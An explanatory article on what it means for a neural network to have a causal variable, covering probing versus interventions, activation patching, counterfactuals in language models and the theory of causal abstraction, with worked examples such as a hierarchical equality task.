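# What it means for a neural network to have a causal variable

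## What is a causal variable, and why is it disputed whether networks have them?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. A training procedure sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. A network can therefore perform a task very well even though nobody has written down a method for performing it. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such a method from the trained network, in the form of an algorithm short enough for a person to follow. Researchers often claim, for example, that a network works out whether two objects match and then uses the result to produce its answer. Whether the objects match is then a causal variable in the simple algorithm, and the researcher claims that something in the network's internal numbers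 corresponds to it and plays the same role in producing the answer.

Researchers disagree about what it takes for a neural network to have a causal variable, even though anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, change any of them and observe the effects. In a blog post on explanation methods, the Stanford AI Lab calls this something of a paradox, because the causal relations between all the components are known exactly, but following the arithmetic step by step does not show whether the network is robust, fair or safe to deploy.

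### A network as a causal model

Most networks consist of layers, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a chain of three functions:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

Here X is the input, H1 and H2 are the hidden layers and Y is the output. Each function typically multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The activation of a unit (or neuron) is the number it produces on a given input, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. A forward pass is one run from input to output.

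These equations are already a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that fixes its value from the values of the others. Usually only a few of the others matter. A variable P is a parent of a variable Q if, for some fixed setting of all the other variables, two values of P make Q's function give different results. The arrows in a causal diagram show which variables are parents of which. If the arrows form no loops, as in the chain above, the inputs determine every other variable, and we can compute the values by working forward from the inputs.

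An intervention replaces the function that sets a variable, most simply with a constant, and leaves the model's other functions unchanged. The variable stops responding to its parents, while everything downstream responds to its new value. Interventions distinguish a causal model from a table of correlations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that a causal model predicts the effects of interventions on a system and entails answers to counterfactual questions about it.

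A tiny network shows the operation at work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe one that computes "x1 and x2", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Rounded to two decimals, its two hidden units and its output are:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

A positive output counts as "true". On the input (0, 1), the hidden units h1 and h2 take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, so the answer is "false", which is correct. If we hold h1 at 1.34 and run the same input again, h2 stays at 0.94 because h1 is not one of its parents, but the output rises to 0.48 and the answer changes to "true".

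A causal model of a disease or an economy is a hypothesis about a system with parts that nobody has measured, whereas the causal model of a neural network is the program itself. Asiaee notes that once the input and intervention are fixed, no randomness remains inside the network, so they determine its activations and output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that networks are closed and controlled systems, so the usual problem of unobserved causes does not arise. The hard part is finding regularities at a level higher than single neurons.

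### The hierarchical equality task

The example throughout will be a small task, a version of which the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983 to study abstract thought in animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, while other primates and several other species have not shown success. Psychologists want to know which computation produces these successes, and the same question applies to a network that has learned the task.

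There is an obvious candidate. Let the four objects be binary inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4, each 0 or 1. The algorithm has three further variables:

- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches, so B1 = 1, but the second pair does not, so B2 = 0. Since B1 and B2 differ, C = 0, and the answer is "no".

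If we keep the same input but hold B2 at 1, B1 is still 1 because B2 is not one of its parents. C compares 1 with 1 and becomes 1, so the answer is "yes". A3 and A4 still differ, but B2 has the value for a matching pair, and the answer depends on B2 rather than on those two objects. Changing A4 to 0 would make no difference, because B2 doesn't depend on A3 or A4 while we hold it at 1.

The algorithm is a causal model in the same sense as the network, only much smaller. Other algorithms can do the same task. With binary inputs, a program could count how many of the four are 1 and answer "yes" whenever the count is even. On 1, 1, 0, 1 the count is three, so both methods answer "no", and they agree on the other fifteen inputs too. But the counting program never compares the members of a pair, and it has no variable that stands for B1. Correct answers therefore cannot show that a system computes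 B1 to reach them.

The networks in actual experiments receive more complex objects than single bits. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and two objects match only if all four numbers agree. The whole input is a vector of sixteen numbers. In the same paper as the two-unit example above, Geiger and colleagues trained a simple network until it solved the task perfectly, then asked whether it computes the two equalities as intermediate values.

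### Why reading a value out is not enough

A natural way to look for B1 is to try to read it from the activations. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's internal state. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a translation model's first hidden layer carries information about whether the input is English or French. Nobody can tell by looking at the activations, so the researcher feeds them to the probe, compares its predictions with the correct labels, and adjusts the probe to reduce the error. If the activations held no information about the language, the error would stay high. For the hierarchical equality task, the labels would record whether the first pair matched.

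A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. In a toy example from Geiger, Lu and colleagues, a network adds three numbers i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, and a third holds k. The output multiplies the unit holding i + j + k by 1 and the other two by 0. On the input 1, 3, 5, the units hold 4, 9 and 5, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit will recover i + j perfectly on every input. Yet replacing the 4 with 100 leaves the output at 9, so a researcher who concluded from the probe that the network first adds i and j and then adds k would be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes more generally that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

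Trained networks also carry such unneeded information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from the models' internal states with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and accuracy was hardly higher for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the models started with. With word vectors trained from scratch, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, a probe could also detect an irrelevant letter scattered at random through half of the strings.

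A more recent paper, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), compares several candidate variables inside one network. It studies small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, trained on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must fit the most recent one still open. Probes could read off how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets lay in the nesting structure, but deleting the directions that carried this information from the activations barely affected performance. Blocking the one attention link through which a closing bracket draws information from its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points on the harder versions of the task, while blocking a random link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Further interventions indicated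 that depth and distance help to set up the link between partners, so the deletions show only that the network can manage without those particular directions.

A variable can also affect a network's output in layers where probes recover it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that had learned to count black shapes in an image without error. They used interchange intervention, also called activation patching, to copy the activations at the position of one shape from a run on an image with two shapes into a run on an image with only that shape. In the middle layers, this swap changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes at those positions recovered the count only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90 per cent accuracy but the same swap did nothing, so anyone relying on probes alone would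 have looked for the count in the wrong layers.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment on a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The experiment broke the probe down into features, which are recurring patterns that a separate tool extracts from activations, and then removed different groups of them. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped the model's output in up to 27 per cent of cases. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6 per cent of cases, and removing random features did so in 1 per cent. It took these removals to identify which features affected the model's behaviour, because the probe's weights did not distinguish them from the features that mattered only to the probe.

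Results like these explain why the field has moved, as Asiaee describes, from observing internal states to modifying them. If B1 does in the network what it does in the algorithm, then changing it should change the answer as the algorithm predicts. But an intervention can also fail because the method doesn't work. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), pushing a language model's internal state towards a different answer changed the answer in none of 400 cases. The push was meant to check that the method worked at all, so the result is uninterpretable and is not evidence that the state plays no causal role.

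### What would make the claim true?

Interventions on neurons raise no philosophical difficulty. The program computes each neuron's value from definite inputs using a formula, and anyone can compute the effects of overriding that value. If a causal variable is something with a place in a causal model, then neurons are causal variables.

B1, by contrast, does not appear in the network's code. To test whether the network has it, a researcher must first decide which activations count as "the first pair matches" and which as "the first pair does not match". Without such a rule, a researcher told to "set B1 to 0" would not know which numbers to write into which neurons. The researcher either chooses the rule or sets up a search for it. The theory of causal abstraction requires that, under this rule, interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects. But a rule may be simple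 or extremely contrived, and more than one may meet this requirement. This leaves open what would make it true that this network has B1 and that a network which merely gives the same answers does not.

One view is that B1 is part of the network's own organisation, whether or not anyone looks for it. Another is that the network has B1 only relative to a chosen map between its activations and the algorithm's variables, so the claim that it has B1 is incomplete until someone states the map. A third is that B1 is only a description, justified because it helps people predict and control what the network does.

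## What does it mean to ask what a network would have done if its internals had been different?

On any of these views, the claim that a network has B1 implies statements about what would have happened under other conditions, such as that the answer would have been "no" if B1 had been 0 on this input. Such statements can be defined briefly for a single activation.

To find what a network would have output on an input x if a unit's activation h had been some number c, we run the network on x through the layer that contains the unit, replace h with c, and compute all later layers with their usual formulas. We write this output as y[h ← c](x) and the output of the ordinary run as y(x). The earlier example of holding h1 at 1.34 in the two-unit "and" network is y[h1 ← 1.34](0, 1). If we overwrite a whole layer of a simple chain instead of one unit, the output no longer depends on x.

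### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, the rungs of a "ladder". Questions of association are about what goes with what in the data. Questions of intervention are about what happens, typically on average, when someone changes a variable. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case that actually turned out differently. Evidence from one rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on a higher one.

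Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should state their claims in these terms, and illustrate the rungs with the example of refusal. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Here y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and h is the model's internal state at some layer.

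- Association: does h predict refusal, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y)? A successful probe answers this question and no more.
- Intervention: does overwriting h with a value c change how often the model refuses? This compares p(y | do(h := c)) with p(y), where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. A difference shows that the edit changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks.
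- Counterfactual: a particular jailbreak x0 led to the state h0 and a harmful answer. What would h0 have had to be for the model to refuse that very prompt? The answer holds for that one run and does not carry over to other prompts without further assumptions.

A made-up example illustrates the difference between the last two. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful prompts, and after an edit it still refuses 50. The edit's average effect is zero, but it could have left every response as it was, or turned all 50 refusals into harmful answers and all 50 harmful answers into refusals. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the responses to each prompt before and after the edit.

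### Can anyone check a claim about a single run?

A researcher can run a network again on the same prompt with one internal state changed, and every number that the change does not affect will come out exactly as before. Yet Joshi and colleagues write that claims about what a model would have output on the same prompt remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". The reason would be obvious in medicine, where a patient who took a drug and recovered cannot go back and not take it.

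Joshi and colleagues base their argument on Pearl's three-step recipe for counterfactuals. Abduction infers the unobserved background factors from what actually happened. Action sets the variable to its new value. Prediction runs the model forward with the background factors held fixed. In their example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have produced if its fifth layer had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". Copying those activations into the run is the action step. They argue that ordinary activation patching lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction, so most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are interventional claims worded as counterfactuals.

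This is hard to accept for a single deterministic run. In Asiaee's formal description of a network, the input is the only background variable, and the researcher already knows it, so there is nothing left to infer in the abduction step. The structural model is the network's own program. A researcher who copies the Colosseum activations into the Eiffel Tower run and reads off the next-word probabilities has therefore completed all three steps. Joshi and colleagues also class as counterfactual the question of whether a set of components S was necessary on one input. The researcher can likewise answer it with one extra run, by checking whether y[S ← 0](x0) ≠ y(x0).

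They are also inconsistent on this point. In one appendix they deny that interchange interventions are counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because the procedure compares outputs across pairs of inputs without justifying what it holds fixed. But their classification of methods places single-prompt patching on the counterfactual rung, and their checklist for authors lists interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence. Elsewhere they call it an open research question when activation patching and counterfactuals coincide.

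Their caution makes more sense for questions about concepts. Suppose we ask whether a model would have refused a jailbreak if its internal state had marked the request as harmful. Like B1, "harmful" appears nowhere in the program, so a researcher needs a rule for which activations count as "harmful". The researcher must then choose one of the many vectors that fit the rule and write it into the run. Researchers who make different choices will run different experiments, and each will get an exact result. Rerunning the network shows what an edit does, but it doesn't show that the edit changed harmfulness and nothing else.

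In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of some vector to a model's internal state. If this reliably shifts behaviour towards refusal, the researcher can use the vector to control refusal. But the vector may mix several concepts, as Joshi and colleagues point out, and other vectors may work equally well. Data in which the concepts vary separately would help, because if sentiment and topic always change together, the examples can't show which of the two a vector represents. A researcher can check what the network would have done with a different activation by changing the activation and running the network. Checking what it would have done if a concept had been different also requires a map from the concept to activations, and the answer depends on which map the researcher uses.

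### What stays fixed

A supposition such as "if h1 had been 0" also doesn't specify what else would have been different. The definition above keeps the input fixed and overrides the unit. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) instead changes the input to reach the new state and lets the unchanged network compute all its activations, because overwriting a neuron can produce a pattern of activations that no input would produce.

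The two procedures give different answers even in the "and" network. On the input (1, 1), its hidden units are 0.60 and 1.28 and its output is 0.08, so the answer is "true". If we overwrite h1 with 0, h2 stays at 1.28 and the output falls to −0.52. If we instead change the input to make h1 equal to 0, we could use (0, 0), where h2 is also 0 and the output is −1.8. If we allow fractions, we could also use roughly (0.36, 1), where h2 is 1.06 and the output is −0.74. Overwriting h1 gives one answer, but changing the input can give a different answer for each suitable input unless we add a rule for choosing among them. Bleher presents the input-changing method as an implementation of Pearl's three steps, but those steps, as stated above, hold the background factors fixed, and this method changes the input, which is the background factor here. Both questions are legitimate, since overwriting h1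 isolates what it contributes and changing the input shows what tends to change along with it.

### When the output is sampled text

In a language model, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in a text, and a separate procedure, the sampler, draws one at random. The network is deterministic, so the randomness in the text comes from the sampler. A researcher who changes an internal state and generates the text again will usually get different words, some because of the edit and some because of new random draws. To find out how the edit alone would have changed the original text, the researcher has to reuse the same random numbers.

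Two causal models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals, as Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Suppose a model asked for its favourite colour answers "blue" half the time and "purple" half the time, whether or not the question contains the word "please". One sampler that would produce these answers tosses a coin and gives "blue" for heads and "purple" for tails. Another does the same when the question has no "please", but swaps the two colours when it does. No experiment on frequencies can tell the samplers apart, because both give each colour half the time in either condition. Now suppose the question had no "please" and the coin came up heads, so the answer was "blue". If the question had contained "please" and the coin had landed the same way, the first sampler would still have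 answered "blue", but the second would have answered "purple".

They therefore specify that the sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the score is the logarithm of the token's probability and the random numbers are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the sampler picks each token with exactly that probability. All the randomness is then in the added numbers, and we can reuse them after an edit.

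If token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, their scores are −0.51 and −0.92. With random additions of 0.2 and 0.5, the totals are −0.31 and −0.42, and A appears because its total is higher. An edit that raises A's probability to 0.7 gives totals of −0.16 and −0.70 with the same additions, so A would still have appeared. An edit that makes the two tokens equally likely gives −0.49 and −0.19, so B would have appeared instead.

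Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built such a sampler for two open models. In one test, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who seeks the Golden Isle and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. The new story diverged from the old one after a few tokens when the sampler used fresh random draws. When it reused the original draws, the story kept the old wording until the captain sighted the island and then ended happily for Maeve, so the difference in the ending is an effect of the name. The method stores the state of the random number generator at every step. Restarting from the same random seed would not line up the draws with their original positions, because the edited opening now counts as part of the input.

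Holding the draws fixed can reveal effects that don't show up in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had a model invent census records for 114 people, and the men and women had the same median income. When they changed a person's sex and reused the draws, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

If nobody recorded the random draws, Ravfogel and colleagues infer them from the text by sampling random numbers that would have led the model to produce each token that appeared. They used this method to examine a technique that edits a model's weights so that it places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model placed the museum in Paris, and generated what the edited model would have written with the same draws. Rome appeared in 54.6 per cent of the results and Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. For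 example, a museum established in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one established in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

These answers depend on the choice of sampler. The Gumbel version keeps the original token unless its probability falls relative to another token's. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that actually appeared. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version for its simplicity and its long use in models of human decisions. Those are reasons to adopt it as a convention, but they aren't evidence of how a given text was produced. The counterfactual has a definite answer when the program actually samples this way and someone has saved the random numbers.

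Another option is to avoid sampling altogether. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) run the model over an existing response under two different prompts and compare the next-token probabilities at every position. They studied prompts about moral conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of one model's verdicts from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent, although a keyword-assisted search found only 113 of 500 responses that mentioned it. Because the response is held fixed, the comparison can locate the suggestion's influence on particular words. However, it excludes any influence that occurs when an early change in wording alters the reasoning that follows.

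### The replacement value is part of the question

People often try to find out what a unit does by "removing" it. A unit in a running network always has some value, so removing it means giving it a different one. Suppose a unit with activation h feeds an output y = ReLU(h − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and h is 3 on the input of interest.

| What replaces h | New value of h | y |
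|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary run) | 3 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| The mean over many inputs | 2 | 1 |
| Random noise, adding or subtracting 1 | 4 or 2 | 3 or 1 |
| The value from another input where h is also 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The value from another input where h is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Depending on the replacement, the unit accounts for all of the output, half of it or none of it. With noise, the output changes on every run, but the average over the two equally likely cases is still 2. Each result is correct because each replacement answers a different question. Setting the unit to zero shows what would happen if it were silent. Setting it to its mean shows what is lost when it no longer varies with the input. Noise tests how sensitive the output is to disturbance, and an interchange intervention tests whether a difference between two inputs passes through this unit.

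Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally consider setting a unit to zero unprincipled, unless zero is the unit's normal resting value. For interchange interventions, they usually pick two inputs that differ in one respect. To study subject-verb agreement, a researcher might run a model on "The manager" and "The managers", copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how far the model's preference shifts between "is" and "are". A unit that responds only to the presence of a noun will have the same value in both runs, so the swap will have no effect, even if setting the unit to zero would ruin the sentence. A null result therefore applies only to the contrast between those two inputs.

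The same dependence affects scores that average over many interventions. One of Asiaee's experiments compressed a network trained to recognise handwritten digits by merging the 512 units of a hidden layer into 256. The test swapped hidden values between pairs of images in both the original and compressed networks, and counted how often the two networks' predictions still agreed. The score was 0.984 when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but 0.559 when the chance was 50 per cent. Reporting only the first score would make the compressed network look like a faithful substitute for the original.

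### Sufficient parts, necessary parts and backups

Researchers often use activation patching to claim that some set of components is "the mechanism" behind a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues object that this claim conflates several properties. Here, a part is sufficient if putting it into the right state produces the behaviour in a run that otherwise lacks it. It is necessary if taking it out of that state removes the behaviour. It is the only mechanism if no other part would do the same job, and neither the test for sufficiency nor the test for necessity shows that.

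A variable can be sufficient for an output without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose y = a OR b, so y is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1. If both are 0 in a run, setting a to 1 changes y to 1, so a is sufficient. But if both are 1, setting a to 0 leaves y at 1, so a is not necessary. If instead y = a AND b, a is necessary but not sufficient, because setting a to 0 when both are 1 changes y to 0, while setting a to 1 when both are 0 leaves y at 0.

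The OR case is what philosophers call overdetermination. In an example that Mueller takes from the literature on causation, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break. A researcher who removes a network's components one at a time will likewise wrongly conclude that neither a nor b matters. If a network held two copies of B1 and its answer changed only when both changed, editing either copy alone would suggest that B1 was absent.

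Mueller expects simultaneous overdetermination in trained networks because they contain much redundancy. Engineers can often delete a good part of a network without much loss of performance. Two neurons may each push a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one makes little difference. But at the time of writing, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. Usually several causes add up, and each has a measurable effect of its own.

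Backups are better documented. In a variant of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. This pattern is called preemption. Mueller cites two examples in language models, the "backup heads" that Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 and the "Hydra effect" that McGrath and colleagues reported the same year. In such cases, a component that contributes little in the ordinary run takes over when researchers disable another. When the takeover is a response to the edit, it must happen later in the computation, because an edit cannot affect anything upstream of it.

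Compensation can hide what a variable contributes to the output. Suppose y = a + b, where b is the larger of 1 − a and 0. In the ordinary run a is 1, so b is 0 and y is 1. If we set a to 0, b rises to 1 and y is still 1, so a seems to have no effect. If we set a to 0 and also hold b at 0, y drops to 0. Both experiments are correct, but they measure different things. The first follows the definition at the start of this section, which lets all later layers run as usual, including any compensation. To measure what a contributed to the ordinary run, we need the second, which stops b from responding.

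The obvious remedy is to intervene on several components together. In the OR example, setting both a and b to 0 turns the output off, which shows that it depends on the pair. But the number of combinations makes this difficult. GPT-2 Small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text), which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller therefore suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time, and removing known components first to see whether others take over their function.

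It also helps to activate a component when it is inactive, as well as disabling it when it is active. In the OR example, activating a in a run where both inputs are 0 reveals its effect at once. Both Mueller and Joshi et al. recommend a version that Heimersheim and Nanda proposed in 2024, in which the researcher copies activations from a successful run into a failed one and vice versa. More varied inputs also help, because two components that always act together on one kind of text may act separately on another.

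Bleher tests groups of neurons by suppressing them together and recording which other neurons change. To limit the number of tests, Bleher tests a larger group only if the smaller groups within it have already shown an effect. In tiny networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants, Bleher found dependencies involving up to five neurons at once. Untrained networks with random weights had structures of similar size, so joint dependence alone doesn't show that training has created a variable.

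### Chains of dependence that break

Counterfactual dependence also does not always carry along a chain. In Mueller's example, which goes back to the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it.

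The hiker ducks if and only if there is a boulder, and dies only if there is a boulder and the hiker doesn't duck. Removing the boulder also removes the ducking, and the two changes cancel, so the hiker survives either way. The same can happen whenever one unit influences another along more than one route, as is usual in a network. If a second variable depends on a first, and a third depends on the second, then the third also depends on the first if every route between them runs through the second and the first can bring about every value of the second. The complete state of a network between two layers can be a bottleneck of this kind, but it is much too large to interpret as a single variable. Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks at the level of neurons or attention heads.

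This matters for circuits, which are diagrams of how a network's components influence one another on a given task. Marks and colleagues (2024) drew one for Pythia-70M, a small language model, on texts in which items numbered 1, 2 and 3 should lead to a 4. Its nodes were features extracted from the model's activations. One feature in the fourth layer responded to succession in general, but the diagram showed nothing leading into it. The method kept only features with a large enough effect on the model's final prediction, and the effects of the features that fed this one were too small.

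Mueller ran the same method again, targeting the activation of the succession feature instead of the model's prediction, and the missing steps appeared. Features in the first layer responded to particular numbers, features in the second to series of numbers in any order, and features in the third to increasing series. In the new diagram, the "general" succession feature also appeared to respond mainly to numbers. But the diagram contained some clutter, such as features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts.

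Requiring every component to affect the output leaves out the steps that produce a variable, but including every local influence makes the diagram unreadable. Mueller recommends keeping some local influences, testing on varied data, and reading each arrow as a claim about only the two nodes it connects. So for a candidate such as B1, even if we show that the objects affect some activations and that those activations affect the answer, we still need an experiment on the whole path to establish that the objects affect the answer through those activations.

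### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often papers word their claims on a higher rung than their methods support. Their pilot study covered 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. They counted probing as association, patching as intervention, and words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 99 of the 185 claims they could score, or 53.5 per cent. In 23 of those 99, the gap was two rungs, typically because a paper used a successful probe to claim that the model "encodes" something. The rate was about the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the lack of a shared vocabulary and do not take it as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

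The figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the ratings under human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16 per cent of them, mostly to where in the paper the claim appeared. Seven models then rated all the claims again from the same instructions. Their agreement (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.66 for the rung of the method but only 0.56 for the rung of the wording, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims that went too far ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across the models. Hedges did not lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When the researchers reclassified 12 claims whose excess rested only on conventional phrasing, the rate fell to 47 per cent.

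The scheme's categories are also inconsistent. The top rung covers both claims that a mechanism is unique and claims about what would have happened in a particular run. Yet Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that calling a circuit "the mechanism" is a failure to rule out alternatives, not a mismatch of rungs. The instructions for raters also place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, while the checklist for authors places it on the association rung. If the raters had followed the checklist, a probing result reported as "the model encodes X" would have counted as a match.

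## When does a group of neurons count as a variable in an algorithm?

Researchers can use the theory of causal abstraction to test a proposed rule for finding B1 in a network's activations. They compare two causal models. The low-level model, L, is the network. The high-level model, H, is the simpler algorithm they propose as a description of the network.

### Two maps and one condition

The comparison uses two maps. The state map τ (tau) takes a complete state of the network, meaning the value of every input, hidden unit and output, and gives the corresponding state of the algorithm. The intervention map ω (omega) takes an intervention on the network and gives the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Let L_i be the network under an intervention i, and Run(L_i) the state it reaches when we run it. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every low-level intervention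 i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Suppose we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. We must get the same state if we instead translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm, and run the algorithm. Supplying an input counts as an intervention here, so this condition also covers ordinary runs.

The two states must agree on every variable of the algorithm. If we overwrite some activations in a way that ω maps to "set B1 to 0", then the network's new state must map to one where B1 is 0, B2 has the value it would have had anyway, and C has the value that follows from both. Some low-level interventions, such as overwriting one neuron out of a large group, may correspond to nothing in the algorithm, and the condition doesn't apply to them. But every state of the algorithm, and every intervention permitted on the algorithm,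 must have at least one counterpart in the network.

### How the definition developed

The idea of an exact transformation comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which examines when two models with different amounts of detail describe the same system. One example is total blood cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that changed it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which, by the account the paper cites, have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and change the risk of disease in opposite directions, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. By the same reasoning, if two ways of writing "B1 = 0" into a group of neurons lead to different answers, that group is not B1 under the rule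 used to match its activations to values of B1.

Rubenstein and colleagues also required ω to preserve order. Removing both light bulbs from a room, for example, does everything that removing one does and more. When one intervention extends another like this, its high-level counterpart must also extend the other's counterpart. Their models were probabilistic, so their condition compares distributions of outcomes, but the equation above can compare single states when the network is deterministic.

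This definition is too loose. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Its example considers each model in only one situation and permits no interventions on either. The condition then holds if τ maps every state of the first model to the one state that the second model reaches, and a map built the same way works in the other direction.

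Allowing any choice of ω is also a problem, because models with different causal structures can then transform into each other. Suppose that X2 copies X1 in one model, while X1 and X2 have separate outside causes in another. In the first we permit only interventions that set X1, and in the second only those that set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs "set X1 to 1" with "set X1 and X2 to 1", the models transform into each other, although X1 causes X2 only in the first.

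Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention fixes some variables and leaves a set of states possible. It corresponds to a high-level intervention only if τ maps that set exactly onto the set of states the high-level intervention leaves possible. In the example with X1 and X2, τ maps every state to itself, so setting X1 alone can correspond only to setting X1 alone, and the two models no longer count as abstractions of each other.

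Even with this rule, it may be impossible to set the high-level variables independently. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and the two high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the count for the left half must be at least 2,500. Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if every possible intervention on the high-level model has a counterpart in the low-level model, so this abstraction is not strong. Variables defined on two overlapping groups of neurons could also be impossible to set independently.

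### One group of neurons for each variable

Constructive abstraction rules out such overlaps by having the researcher divide the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover group for those that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. For each high-level variable X, the researcher also chooses a map, π_X, from the activations in X's group to the values of X. These choices determine the two larger maps, τ, which applies the π maps group by group, and ω, which covers the interventions that overwrite whole groups. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if it is an exact transformation under the resulting τ and ω. A group of neurons therefore counts as B1 only as part of a complete assignment, which also specifies the groups for B2, C and the inputs.

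Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it perhaps the paradigmatic one and particularly useful for AI models. Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from minor technical exceptions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are not constructive, so requiring separate groups excludes some strong abstractions.

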